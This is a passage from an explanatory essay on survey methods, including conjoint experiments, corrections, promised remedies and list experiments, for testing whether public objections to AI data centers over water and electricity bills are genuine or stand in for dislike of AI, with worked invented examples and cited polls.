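The AMCE also depends on how often the computer shows each value. In the invented study, the AMCE of water was −16 when half of the data centers were for AI. If 80% were, it would be about −11, because water matters less to respondents when a data center is for AI. Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai pointed out in 2022 that most researchers show every combination equally often for convenience, and proposed weighting the combinations by how common they are in the real world.

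Economists avoid some of this by converting effects into money. In the example, each extra dollar on the monthly bill subtracts 1.5 points and high water use subtracts 16, so avoiding high water use is worth about $11 a month to the average respondent. Yang and Woo (2026), in *Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea*, used a similar design, a discrete choice experiment, with about 1,000 people to estimate how much compensation residents would want for a nearby data center. They combined it with contingent valuation, which asks people directly about sums of money. They also studied how people perceive invisible risks such as electromagnetic fields, which hardly appear in American polls, and benefits including libraries and district heating from the building's waste heat.

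An exchange rate like this makes sense only for people who are willing to trade, and most people in Heatmap's October poll would not accept any payment. An average price calculated from a forced choice would include them as if they had a price.

### Who runs the data center

The most relevant conjoint so far comes from Germany. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025) reports two experiments on whether the public cares about "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the computers and data a country depends on. European governments increasingly talk about this goal.

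In their first experiment, they showed some respondents a vignette, a short text that brought up digital sovereignty, and then asked all respondents about building more data centers in Germany. Those who read the vignette were only marginally more supportive.

The second was a conjoint about data centers in people's own communities. The features included the operator's nationality, the energy source, and the effects on local electricity prices, water and the economy. People strongly favored German or European operators over American or Chinese ones. Nationality had a large effect even compared with substantial increases in electricity prices. Heering (2025) wrote in a thread about the results that nationality had the largest effect of any feature, and that local electricity prices and water use also mattered a lot.

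Together, these results indicate that both the company's nationality and concerns about water and prices drive the backlash. On average, Germans were more willing to accept a data center with the same water use if the company was German rather than American, so water use can't be the whole objection. But when the company's nationality was the same, people still preferred data centers that used less water and raised prices less.

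How much nationality outweighs price depends on the range of each that the study tested. Going from a German operator to a Chinese one is about as big a change in nationality as the question could include, while a price increase could always be larger. Nationality also has no unit, so it has no equivalent of a 10% price rise. Even so, the price increases in the study were substantial, and the operator still mattered more.

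It is less clear why Germans object to foreign operators. They may be afraid that a foreign government could read their data or shut off a service in a dispute. They may resent profits going abroad, or dislike Silicon Valley or President Trump. Foreign ownership combines all of these possible reasons, just as the phrase "AI data center" combines a purpose with a size. The result also transfers poorly to the United States, where the companies that people complain about are mostly American. An American version would have to compare something like local and national ownership, or a big technology company and a bank.

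The two German experiments also suggest that researchers can miss a driver of public attitudes if they test for it only by reminding people of it. If Heering and Voeten had run only the vignette, they might have concluded that Germans don't care about digital sovereignty, but the conjoint shows that people care a great deal about who operates a data center. Perhaps they already held this view, so reading about it changed nothing, or perhaps the argument seemed too abstract until they were considering a particular company. Similarly, if a paragraph about the dangers of AI failed to raise opposition to data centers in an American survey, that wouldn't show that AI is irrelevant to that opposition.

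Heering and Voeten conclude that opposition to data centers depends on existing political divisions. By Heering's account, though, supporters of different parties wanted much the same things from a data center and differed mainly over its energy source. Voters for the far-right AfD didn't care whether it ran on fossil fuels or renewables, while voters for the Greens and the left-wing Die Linke strongly preferred renewables. We would expect this if people respond to what each feature means to them, whereas a halo effect wouldn't make Green voters more sensitive to the energy source than to water use.

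In October, the polling group Data for Progress and GoodPower, which wants the growth in data centers to pay for more clean energy, ran a survey experiment that showed Americans hypothetical designs for AI data centers. According to Heatmap's *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers* (2026), protecting electricity rates won people over, while replacing gas power with solar might not be enough to get local approval. Leah Qusba, GoodPower's chief executive, told Heatmap that Americans want guarantees that their bills won't rise, along with upgrades to the grid and to their homes, such as rooftop solar panels and heat pumps.

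The result for solar deserves some trust because GoodPower would presumably have preferred the opposite. The result for rates is consistent with the stated motive of opponents who say they object to higher bills, though it doesn't show that they have no other objection. People may well support a project more if it protects their rates and still vote against it. Polls that attach conditions to a project can also address whether they would.

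### An average can differ from the majority

Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik, in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022), argued that political scientists often misread the AMCE. They showed that a feature can have a positive AMCE even when most people dislike it, because the AMCE combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it.

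Suppose 100 residents choose between data centers that differ in operator and in their effect on bills. Sixty of them care mainly about bills. If the bills are the same, they slightly prefer a technology company, which they think will be better run. The other 40 care mainly about the operator and want a local company. The two groups rank the four possible data centers like this:

| Rank | 60 residents | 40 residents |
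|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technology company, same bills | Local company, same bills |
| 2 | Local company, same bills | Local company, higher bills |
| 3 | Technology company, higher bills | Technology company, same bills |
| 4 | Local company, higher bills | Technology company, higher bills |

The computer draws two data centers at random from the four, and residents toss a coin if it draws the same one twice. The 60 residents who prefer data centers run by technology companies choose a locally run one 37.5% of the time it appears, and the 40 who prefer local ownership choose one 75% of the time. Overall, locally run data centers win 52.5% of the time and company-run ones win 47.5%, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of local ownership is +5 points. A newspaper that reported "Residents want local data centers" based on this result would be wrong about 60 of the 100 residents.

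In a reply, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023), Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto accept that the AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, and argue that it should. Voters almost never face two candidates who are identical except for one feature, and when the options differ in several ways, a strong preference decides a vote far more often than a weak one. The AMCE measures how much a feature changes the expected share of the vote, which is what a candidate wants to know. In the example, switching to a local operator would bring in five more votes out of 100 on average, because the 40 always vote on the operator and the 60 use it only to break ties.

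Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different questions. The AMCE can be used to measure how much a concern contributes to total opposition, but not whether most opponents care about AI, because an AMCE of −18 for AI might come from a few people who would never accept it or from many who are slightly put off. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik show how to calculate the smallest and largest share of people who could prefer a feature, given its AMCE. Researchers can also look at approval of whole combinations of features, as the five groups in the invented study illustrate.

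Strength of feeling matters a lot in local politics because the 40 residents who care about the operator are more likely than the other 60 to attend a zoning hearing.

### Showing or hiding the water figure

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen's design, which shows some people a fact and hides it from others, comes closest to a direct test for proxies. It fits easily into a conjoint because the computer can leave a row out of the table at random. In their conjoint on US Supreme Court nominees, they sometimes left out the nominee's party, since people may guess the party from the nominee's race.

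For data centers, the computer would sometimes leave out the water row. If people dislike AI data centers only because they assume AI uses a lot of water, the AI label should stop mattering once they read a low water figure. Suppose that in the invented study, one person in eight assumes a banking data center uses a million gallons a day, and seven in eight assume an AI data center does. The percentages already given then determine approval without the water row.

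| Water row | Banking and photo storage | Training AI models | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 53% | 23% | −30 points |
| 50,000 gallons a day | 56% | 30% | −26 points |
| 1 million gallons a day | 32% | 22% | −10 points |

When the table gives a water figure of 50,000 gallons, the AI label's effect falls only from 30 points to 26. The four lost points came from guesses about water. The other 26 remain even though people know the building uses little water, and they match the 26% of people for whom AI is a sufficient reason to refuse. A developer who thought the label was unpopular only because of water would be mostly wrong about these people.

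When the water figure is a million gallons, the AI label's effect shrinks by 20 points. This happens because the 16% who would refuse over either water or AI have already refused over the water, so adding the label can't reduce support among them. The drop doesn't show that the reaction to AI was mostly about water. Acharya and colleagues warn that such a reduction combines what people infer from the label with how the label's effect changes with the information itself. It's therefore best to test for a proxy in the row where the stated harm is small.

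The same design works in the other direction, which is closer to what commentators mean when they call the water complaint a proxy. The computer would vary the water figure and sometimes leave out the building's purpose. When the purpose is given as banking, high water use lowers approval by 24 points. When the purpose is left out, people may take a million gallons a day as a sign that the building is for AI. If seven in eight people assumed AI at that level and only one in eight did at 50,000 gallons, high water use would lower approval by about 30 points. The extra six points would be a reaction to AI that a pollster would record as concern about water.

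People also have to believe the figure. A resident who distrusts the developer may read "50,000 gallons" and assume the real number is ten times higher. Her opposition would then look like dislike of AI. Researchers could add a row showing who checked the figure, such as the company, a state regulator or a local university. If approval rose sharply when the university had checked it, much of the apparent AI effect would come from doubts about the company's honesty.

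### Whether the choices match real votes

People in a conjoint experiment choose between hypothetical options, so approving a data center has no consequences for them. The best evidence that their answers reflect real choices comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities let residents vote by secret ballot, until the early 2000s, on whether individual foreigners should become citizens. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet describing the applicants, including their country of origin, education and job.

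In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Yamamoto used the results of these referendums to test several survey designs. Years after the votes, they gave a representative sample of the same population similar descriptions of imaginary applicants, and compared how much each characteristic affected the survey answers with how much it had affected the votes. The design that came closest was a conjoint in which people compared two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates were within two percentage points of the real effects.

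The Swiss voters also had a reason to hide their motives. Hainmueller and Hangartner had earlier found that an applicant's country of origin affected the real votes more than language skills or economic credentials did. The share of "no" votes was about 40% higher for people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of Europe. When federal court rulings forced municipalities to hand these decisions to elected councils, the number of people who became citizens rose by about 60%. Councils had to justify rejections formally, and a court would not have accepted Turkish origin as a reason. The survey detected a motive that people could act on in a secret ballot but could hardly defend in public, as a test for pretexts must.

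A Swiss leaflet resembles a conjoint table much more than a dispute over a data center does. Voters knew little about most applicants beyond what was printed, whereas county residents may argue over a data center for a year, with lawn signs and rumors about secret deals. The leaflet could also state facts such as an applicant's birthplace, while the water use of an unbuilt data center is a company's forecast. The study checked the effects of applicants' characteristics, not the overall level of approval, so it doesn't show that a data center with 56% approval in a conjoint would win a vote.

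The November ballot measures would allow a closer check. Researchers could run a conjoint among residents of places that voted, basing the tables on the terms of each measure and the facilities companies had proposed there, and see whether the results predict where restrictions won by the largest margins. They would have to compare margins because the side that wanted restrictions won nearly everywhere.

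## Does opposition fall when the stated harm is removed

Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the belief behind it. If people oppose a data center because they think it will drain the town's wells, convincing them that it won't should win some of them over. If the wells are a proxy for another concern, people will believe the wells are safe and still oppose the data center.

There are three ways to test this. A correction changes what people believe about the project but not the project itself, such as by telling them that the cooling system uses less water than they thought. A remedy changes the project, as when a developer promises to install dry coolers or pay for new power lines. A promised remedy reduces opposition only if people care about the harm and believe the promise. Compensation leaves the harm in place and offers something in return, usually money, so it tests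 whether people will accept a harm in exchange for something else, not which harm they object to.

### Changed beliefs and changed positions

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. Everyone reads about a planned data center, and one group also reads a correction from the state water agency. In this invented example, the answers look like this:

| | No correction | Correction | Difference |
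|---|---|---|---|
| Expect serious harm to the water supply | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Oppose the data center | 65% | 63% | −2 points |

For every 100 people, the correction changed 20 beliefs about water and two positions on the data center.

belief-to-opposition ratio = change in opposition ÷ change in belief = 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1

About one in ten people who changed their belief also changed their position. This figure is a Wald estimate, which can be calculated without identifying the people the correction persuaded. Comparing people who believed the correction with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who believe reassuring news about data centers probably already liked them better.

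The ratio assumes that the correction affects opposition only by changing beliefs about water, which could easily be false. People who learn that the water agency has checked the plans may conclude that officials are also watching the noise and the bills, so some of the two-point drop would not come from changed beliefs about water. A correction can also annoy people who feel lectured. If it won over four people in 100 and irritated two others into opposition, the drop would still be two points, but the true ratio would be 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the correction didn't make anyone more worried about water.

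A ratio of 0.1 doesn't mean that the other nine in ten were using water as a proxy. Some of them expected harm to the water supply but supported the data center anyway, perhaps for the jobs, so they had no opposition to drop. If 16 of the 20 people who changed their belief had been opponents, then two of those 16, or one in eight, dropped their opposition after the correction. Others among the 16 may have had another sufficient reason to oppose it, such as their electricity bills.

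With 1,000 people in each group, the two-point drop also has a margin of error of about four points. The real drop could be zero, or it could be six points, which would make the ratio 0.3. Researchers would need about 18,000 people in each group to measure the drop to within a point.

### Putting the numbers in context

Some commentators think people object to data centers' water use because they have nothing to compare it with. Clark and Halsey tested this in Caltech's December 2025 survey of registered voters. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in July 2022 while training an AI model. A random third also read that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter.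 The rest read no comparison.

The comparisons made little difference. More than 60% opposed a local data center and more than a quarter were unsure.

That would count against water and electricity as drivers of opposition if the comparisons had made people less worried about them, but Clark and Halsey's report includes no measure of worry. There is reason to doubt that they did. Seven golf courses may sound modest, but 17 Olympic pools may sound like a lot, and 100,000 homes' worth of electricity is unlikely to reassure someone worried about the grid. If the comparisons calmed some people and alarmed others, the average belief may not have moved, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Every group had also just read that these data centers use a large amount of electricity and water, which may have shaped their views before they saw any comparison. Finally, with about 750 people in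 each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than five points.

### Messages that did change beliefs

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effects of claims about both AI's energy harms and its energy benefits, although they asked about regulating AI companies rather than building data centers. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could consume as much electricity as whole countries, and two read that it could cut energy use in buildings. In each pair, one text attributed the claim to a scientist and the other to the news. The fifth group read nothing.

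People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale of the same length.

| | Belief about AI's effect on the environment | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average with no message | 8.5 | 41.7 |
| Change after the negative message | −29.4 | +5.4 |
| Change after the positive message | +20.5 | −4.2 |

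The negative message moved support for regulation by 0.19 points for each point it moved belief, and the positive message by 0.21. The ratios are close, but neither is precise, because the negative message's effect on support for regulation is only just distinguishable from chance and the positive message's effect isn't. They compare points on a scale, so they don't mean that one person in five changed sides. Still, they suggest that beliefs about the environment have some influence on what people want done about AI, and that a large change in belief leads to a much smaller change in policy views.

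The negative message mentioned only energy and emissions, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points. Some of its effect on regulation may have come through these lower expectations, and if so, the assumption behind the ratio fails. The complaint about energy produced some of the dislike of AI here, whereas commentators who call environmental complaints a cover for that dislike assume that it came first.

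Whether the text credited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test a message from an AI company or a developer, the sources of most reassurance about data centers.

### The 31-point swing

*Data Centers* (2026), a report from the Rainey Center, a policy group, covers a May survey of 1,010 registered voters. It reports that support for data centers "swings by a net +31 points" when voters learn that the centers recycle water, and concludes that opposition rests on misinformation.

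The survey told people that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. It then asked whether this changed their view. The information made 37% more supportive and 6% less supportive, by their own account, which the Rainey Center calculated as a net gain of 31 points. The remaining 57% reported no change or weren't sure.

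The Rainey Center result doesn't show a 31-point rise in support, because the survey didn't ask people whether they supported data centers both before and after the message, or compare them with people who hadn't read it. Elsewhere in the survey, 29% viewed data centers favorably and 48% unfavorably. If all 29% said they now felt more supportive, and so did another 8% who were still opposed but slightly less hostile, the result would be the same 37% without anyone changing sides.

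People may also say yes to be agreeable when a pollster gives them a reassuring fact and asks if it helped. The survey tested eight other arguments for data centers, and all had net scores between 24 and 37. The argument that AI can keep prices low scored 33, compared with 31 for water recycling, so there is little reason to think the water recycling score has much to do with water. According to the Rainey Center, the water recycling message scored 20 in March. Its score had risen by May even though opposition to local data centers had also grown, which would be unlikely if the score measured real movement toward support.

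The message also leaves out the water that open cooling towers evaporate, so it may have misled some of the people it reassured.

Masley cited the 31 points in his August essay. After a reader explained in the comments how the Rainey Center had calculated the figure, he thanked the reader and promised to edit the post.

### When beliefs change and intentions don't

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that measured beliefs and intentions about vaccines separately. The trial randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read either one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or an unrelated text. One message, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explained that there was no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The others described the diseases, showed pictures of sick children,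 or told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

The correction reduced the share of parents who thought that vaccines cause autism. But neither it nor the other messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. Among parents with the least favorable attitudes toward vaccines, the correction lowered stated intent to vaccinate. About 70% of those who read the unrelated text said they were very likely to vaccinate, compared with 45% of those who read the correction.

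Nyhan and colleagues suggested that wary parents defended their position by calling other objections to mind, as people who are rationalizing would. But wary parents were a small part of the sample, and Kathryn Haglin found no such backfire when she repeated a similar experiment on flu vaccines in 2017. The main result, a corrected belief with no change in intentions, is better supported. Intentions did not change partly because most parents already intended to vaccinate, whereas opposition to data centers has far more room to fall.

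### What a failed correction can mean

Opposition may have been about water even if a correction about water leaves it unchanged, because several other factors could also explain that result.

The correction may not have changed the belief, and researchers won't know unless the survey measures it. One likely cause is distrust of the messenger, given how badly data center developers did in Cole's experiment. One of Masley's readers thought non-disclosure agreements between companies and local officials had made this distrust worse, because people who hear about secret deals won't trust a company's figures.

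Researchers can separate distrust of the messenger from indifference to the harm by giving the same correction from two sources. The results might look like this, in invented figures:

| Source of the correction | Fall in the share expecting water harm | Fall in opposition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 4 points | 1 point | 0.25 |
| A state university | 20 points | 5 points | 0.25 |

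The ratio shows that water matters equally in both cases and that the developer persuaded fewer people. Looking only at the developer's one-point gain would make water seem hardly to matter. If the university had changed the beliefs of 20 people in 100 but none of their positions, the water complaint would look much more like a proxy.

People may also accept a correction in general but reject it for their own town. Water use varies greatly between data centers, so a resident can believe that a typical data center uses little water and still expect the one down the road to use a lot. A survey with questions only about data centers in general would count her as having accepted the correction.

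Timing may matter too. Someone who has put up a lawn sign is unlikely to drop her opposition during a ten-minute survey, even if she has just learned something that will eventually change her mind. Interviewing people again a few weeks later would detect delayed changes in attitude and show whether the corrected belief had lasted.

Some beliefs hardly change, so researchers can't use counterarguments to test whether they drive opposition. In the Rainey Center's survey, 60% of voters thought AI would destroy jobs, and three counterarguments barely changed that. To test whether fear for jobs drives opposition to data centers, researchers will have to change the project instead.

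### Promised remedies

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls the public on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules. Of these, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. When the choice was between a ban and a data center with safety guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data center (AI Policy Institute, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* says the guardrails cover safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers.

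Opposition to data centers falls by 19 points when a company agrees to rules about AI, even though none of those rules makes a data center use less water or electricity. If opposition were only about local harm, the rules shouldn't reduce it, so this is some of the most direct evidence that AI drives opposition for part of the public.

It depends, though, on what people took the guardrails to mean. They may have assumed that a data center with mandatory safeguards would be well supervised and that officials would watch its water use too, which is the information equivalence problem again. The question about a facility with no rules may also have put some people off by making it sound reckless.

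Rules that don't mention AI seem to be just as popular. In July, ARI asked voters about a data center that would have to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needs and go through a public review. Of those voters, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. ARI didn't ask about the same data center without the requirements, so its poll can't show whether they reduced opposition. Its respondents may also have been friendlier to begin with, since only 29% thought communities should limit construction because the costs outweigh the benefits. But if voters like any sensible-sounding set of rules, the 19-point drop can't be credited to AI safety in particular.

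A pollster could test this by randomly giving each person one of four descriptions, which include AI rules, rules on water and bills, both, or neither. If AI is the main driver, the AI rules alone should lower opposition nearly as much as both sets together.

The AI Policy Institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center built with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question that asked people to choose between a regulated data center (74%) and an unregulated one (6%), so they don't show how many people would accept a regulated one. The 47% is a better guide to that.

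Other remedies have also had large effects. Climate Power (2026) found net opposition of 16 points to data centers powered by fossil fuels and net support of 25 points for those powered by clean energy. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and its question was about construction in general rather than nearby. In October, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental effects.

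A promise in a poll takes effect immediately because the pollster presents it as fact, but people have to hear about a real promise and believe it. On March 4, several large data center developers signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to pay for the new power generation they need. Opposition kept rising that spring, but this doesn't show that electricity bills weren't the real objection, because by May only 9% of voters had heard about the signing, according to the Rainey Center. Even when the survey described the pledge, only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

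Pollsters can also run the test in reverse, by adding a harm and seeing whether support falls. Plautz and Marshall report that in POLITICO's January poll, support for a local data center halved when the question added a $10 increase in monthly energy bills. At $25, 48% of those who had been open to a data center said they would oppose it. Bills clearly matter to these people, and some of the collapse in support during 2026 may come from supporters who learned to expect higher bills. But removing the increase wouldn't necessarily win over existing opponents, since many of them may have other reasons.

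### What people would accept in return

In its June survey, the University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to say how large the rebate would have to be for them to support the project. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost $240 million if paid to everyone in a median-sized county. Twenty-two percent would accept only a payment above $1 million.

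Higher electricity bills can't account for prices this high. If a data center added $25 to a household's monthly bill, $10,000 would cover the increase for 33 years, and the rebate would go to each resident rather than each household. People presumably also wanted compensation for noise, a changed landscape and the risk that the company was hiding something, or were just opening a negotiation with a high number. The median rose with income, from $10,000 for people in households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those above $150,000. This suggests that many treated the question as a real trade, because $10,000 is worth less to someone who already has plenty of money.

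The median probably understates what it would take to win over firm opponents, because the 2,642 people who answered included everyone without an opinion, about a fifth of the group, who would presumably accept less money. Heatmap found far more resistance in October, but opposition had grown by then. Heatmap also asked about a cash payment, which may feel more like a bribe than a tax rebate arranged through the local government.

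People who refuse a data center at any price don't necessarily object to AI. A farmer may turn down a million dollars because she thinks the data center will dry up her well, while someone who objects to AI on principle may accept $10,000 because he thinks the data center will be built somewhere anyway. Offering money can even reduce support, as it did in a Swiss town where the government wanted to store nuclear waste.

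How a company spends the money may be more revealing than the amount. The UVA National Security Institute ran another experiment to learn which kinds of investment the public would prefer from a developer. It randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and asked for their views before and after. The institute's overview describes the design but not the results. Asking the same people twice avoids the Rainey Center's mistake, because the researchers can count how many changed sides. A version designed to detect proxy grievances would offer a town the same sum for its water system, its power grid or its schools. People who are worried mainly about water should prefer the water system, since that investment would partly address their concern. If the schools did equally well, the opposition would look more like an objection to getting nothing in return.

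## List experiments

The tests described so far work best when people answer honestly. A list experiment is meant for people who might not. For example, a resident who fears AI will wipe out humanity might be embarrassed to say so and tell a pollster that she objects to the noise instead. In a list experiment, she reports only how many items on a list apply to her, so nobody learns whether that fear is one of them.

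### An example about data centers

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. One group gets a short list and is asked, "How many of these things would bother you about a data center near your home? Please tell us only how many, not which ones."

- It would use a lot of electricity.
- It would bring few permanent jobs.
- It would bring too many newcomers to the area.
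- I would be able to see it from my house.

The other group gets a long list, which has the same four items and one more:

- It would help companies build AI that could wipe out humanity.

A computer shuffles the items so that the one about AI doesn't stand out. The answers might look like this, in invented figures:

| Number of items that would bother the person | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
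| 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 2 | 41% | 35% |
| 3 | 21% | 28% |
| 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | not possible | 2% |
| Average | 1.90 | 2.22 |

Chance decided who saw which list, so the four ordinary items should bother both groups about equally. The difference between the averages therefore estimates the share of people whom the AI item bothers:

estimate = average count on the long list − average count on the short list = 2.22 − 1.90 = 0.32, or 32%

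The difference in means between the long-list and short-list groups estimates the share of people bothered by the AI item. If one person answered "three", nobody can tell whether she was counting that item. The researchers then ask the short-list group a yes-or-no question about the AI item, since those people haven't seen it yet. If the list estimate is 32% and 24% say yes when asked directly, the eight-point gap estimates the share of people who hide the fear.

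### Why lists need so many people

The 32% is less precise than it looks. The counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, so

standard error = √(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) = 0.045

The margin of error is about twice the standard error, or nine points, so the true share could be from 23% to 41%. Asking all 2,000 people directly would have given a margin of about two points. A list is less precise because only half of the people see the item being studied, and people's differing views on electricity and jobs add noise to the counts.

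The eight-point gap between the list and the direct question is smaller than the list's margin of error, so the researchers couldn't tell it from chance. They would need more than 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculated that a typical list experiment is about 14 times as variable as a direct question. A list experiment would therefore need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

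A list can still estimate how common a view is more accurately than a direct question, even when it can't show that anyone is hiding the view. In the example, the direct question would be eight points too low on average, while the list would typically be off by four or five points in either direction. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, a list tends to be more accurate once the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000.

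Researchers can also make a list more precise by choosing ordinary items that seldom bother the same person, which keeps the counts close together. The example does this with too few jobs and too many newcomers. Researchers can also give everyone two different short lists and add the AI item to one of them at random. Everyone then sees the item once, which cuts the variance roughly in half and would reduce the margin in the example from nine points to about six.

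### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The estimate depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the extra item doesn't change how people answer the others. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might feel that the view from her house is too trivial to mention. If one person in ten left out an ordinary item for this reason, the estimate would fall from 32% to 22%.

The other assumption is that people count the extra item truthfully, which is hardest for people at the top of the scale. A man who is bothered by all four ordinary items and also fears AI can answer honestly only by saying "five", which reveals his fear. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*. If the 2% who said "five" in the example had said "four" instead, the estimate would have been 30%. A similar problem, a *floor effect*, occurs if the ordinary items bother hardly anyone, because even an answer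 of "one" would then point to the AI item. A good list therefore includes something that bothers most people and something that bothers few.

Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai published a test in 2012 that can detect some violations of the assumptions. In the example, 34% of the short-list group counted at most one item, but only 26% of the long-list group did. If both assumptions hold, the missing 8% are people with exactly one ordinary worry who also fear AI, which raised their count from one to two. If 40% of the long-list group had counted at most one item, the same subtraction would give −6%, which is impossible for a share of people. The test detects negative shares that are too large to be due to chance. Blair, Coppock and Moor had enough information to run it on 166 list experiments, and 160 passed.

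A list experiment can pass the standard tests and still give wrong results, because people can also answer incorrectly through carelessness. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) checked two list experiments against official records of who had voted in the 2017 elections in New Zealand and Britain. Both lists passed the standard tests. People are often embarrassed to admit that they didn't vote, and both lists found more nonvoters than the direct question did, which researchers usually take as a sign that a list is working. But the records showed that the lists found more by counting more voters as nonvoters, not by getting more nonvoters to admit it. The lists also made more errors overall than the direct question.

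Suppose some people don't bother to count and pick a number at random. Their average would be 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, the same difference as if half of them held the hidden view. If a tenth of the public answered this way and nobody feared AI, the estimate would still be 5%. That error matters little for a common view, but it could account for most of the estimate for a rare one.

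*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) found only one other study that compared a list experiment with records on individuals. In that study, of tax evasion by firms in Uganda, the list did worse too, with a false positive rate of about 18% compared with 5% for a direct question. The direct question also did poorly, missing about 85% of evaders. Lists seem to be a poor way to correct for mild embarrassment, and they may not work well for serious secrets.

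Strong feelings can also distort a list experiment. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups on a list they felt antipathy toward. The short list named labor unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the long list added immigrants. Among people on the political left, the average count was lower for the long list, which implies that an impossible −11% of them disliked immigrants. Rinken and colleagues suspect that some of these people gave a lower count than leaving out immigrants required, so that nobody could associate them with prejudice. The result is only marginally distinguishable from chance, but an opponent of data centers might do the same with an item like "I would welcome a data center near my home".

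### How much people usually hide

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation, and drug use was an early subject. James Kuklinski and his colleagues made it well known in political science in the 1990s, when they studied racial attitudes by asking people how many things on a list made them angry or upset. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, the short list named higher gasoline taxes, million-dollar contracts for athletes and corporations that pollute, and the long list added "a black family moving in next door". Among white Southerners, the average was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the long one, giving an estimate that 42% were angry or upset about the added item. Few pollsters would have expected that many to say so openly.

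Later results have been less dramatic. Blair, Coppock and Moor looked for every list experiment run by the end of 2017, and analyzed 264 that also had a direct question on the same subject. They measured sensitivity bias as the direct answer minus the list estimate, so a negative number means people underreport something when asked directly.

| Subject | Experiments | Average bias in direct answers |
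|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 points |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 points |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 points |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 point |
| Prejudice over sexual orientation | 16 | −1 point |
| Opposing an authoritarian government | 13 | −8 points |
| Supporting an authoritarian government | 21 | +14 points |

The average biases for voting and for all three kinds of prejudice are not statistically distinguishable from zero. People mislead pollsters when an honest answer could put them in prison, but on most other subjects the bias averages less than ten points. Blair and colleagues were surprised by how little prejudice people seemed to hide. They caution that list experiments are too imprecise to rule out small biases, and that individual studies varied widely around these averages.

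An eight-point bias is therefore a reasonable guess for a moderately sensitive subject, and a survey of 2,000 people would usually miss it. If a survey of that size found no gap between a list experiment and a direct question about fear of AI, it would show only that very large numbers of people aren't hiding the fear.

### Motives that people don't know they have

A list experiment can't reveal a motive that a person doesn't recognize in herself, because it only hides her answer from others, such as the pollster and the neighbors. If her objection to the noise is a rationalization, she will count noise among her concerns and leave out AI, just as she would if the pollster asked her directly. Bursztyn and colleagues make the same point about people who misreport to protect their self-image.

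A list can sometimes uncover a motive that people do know about. After the 2007 elections in Kenya, Eric Kramon surveyed 1,927 people using two versions of a long list. One version added the item "You received money from a party or politician", and the other added "You voted for a party or politician because they gave you money". The list and the direct question gave similar results for receiving money. The list estimate for voting because of the money works out at about 23%, clearly higher than the share who admitted it directly. Respondents were apparently willing to say that they took the money but reluctant to say that it had influenced their vote.

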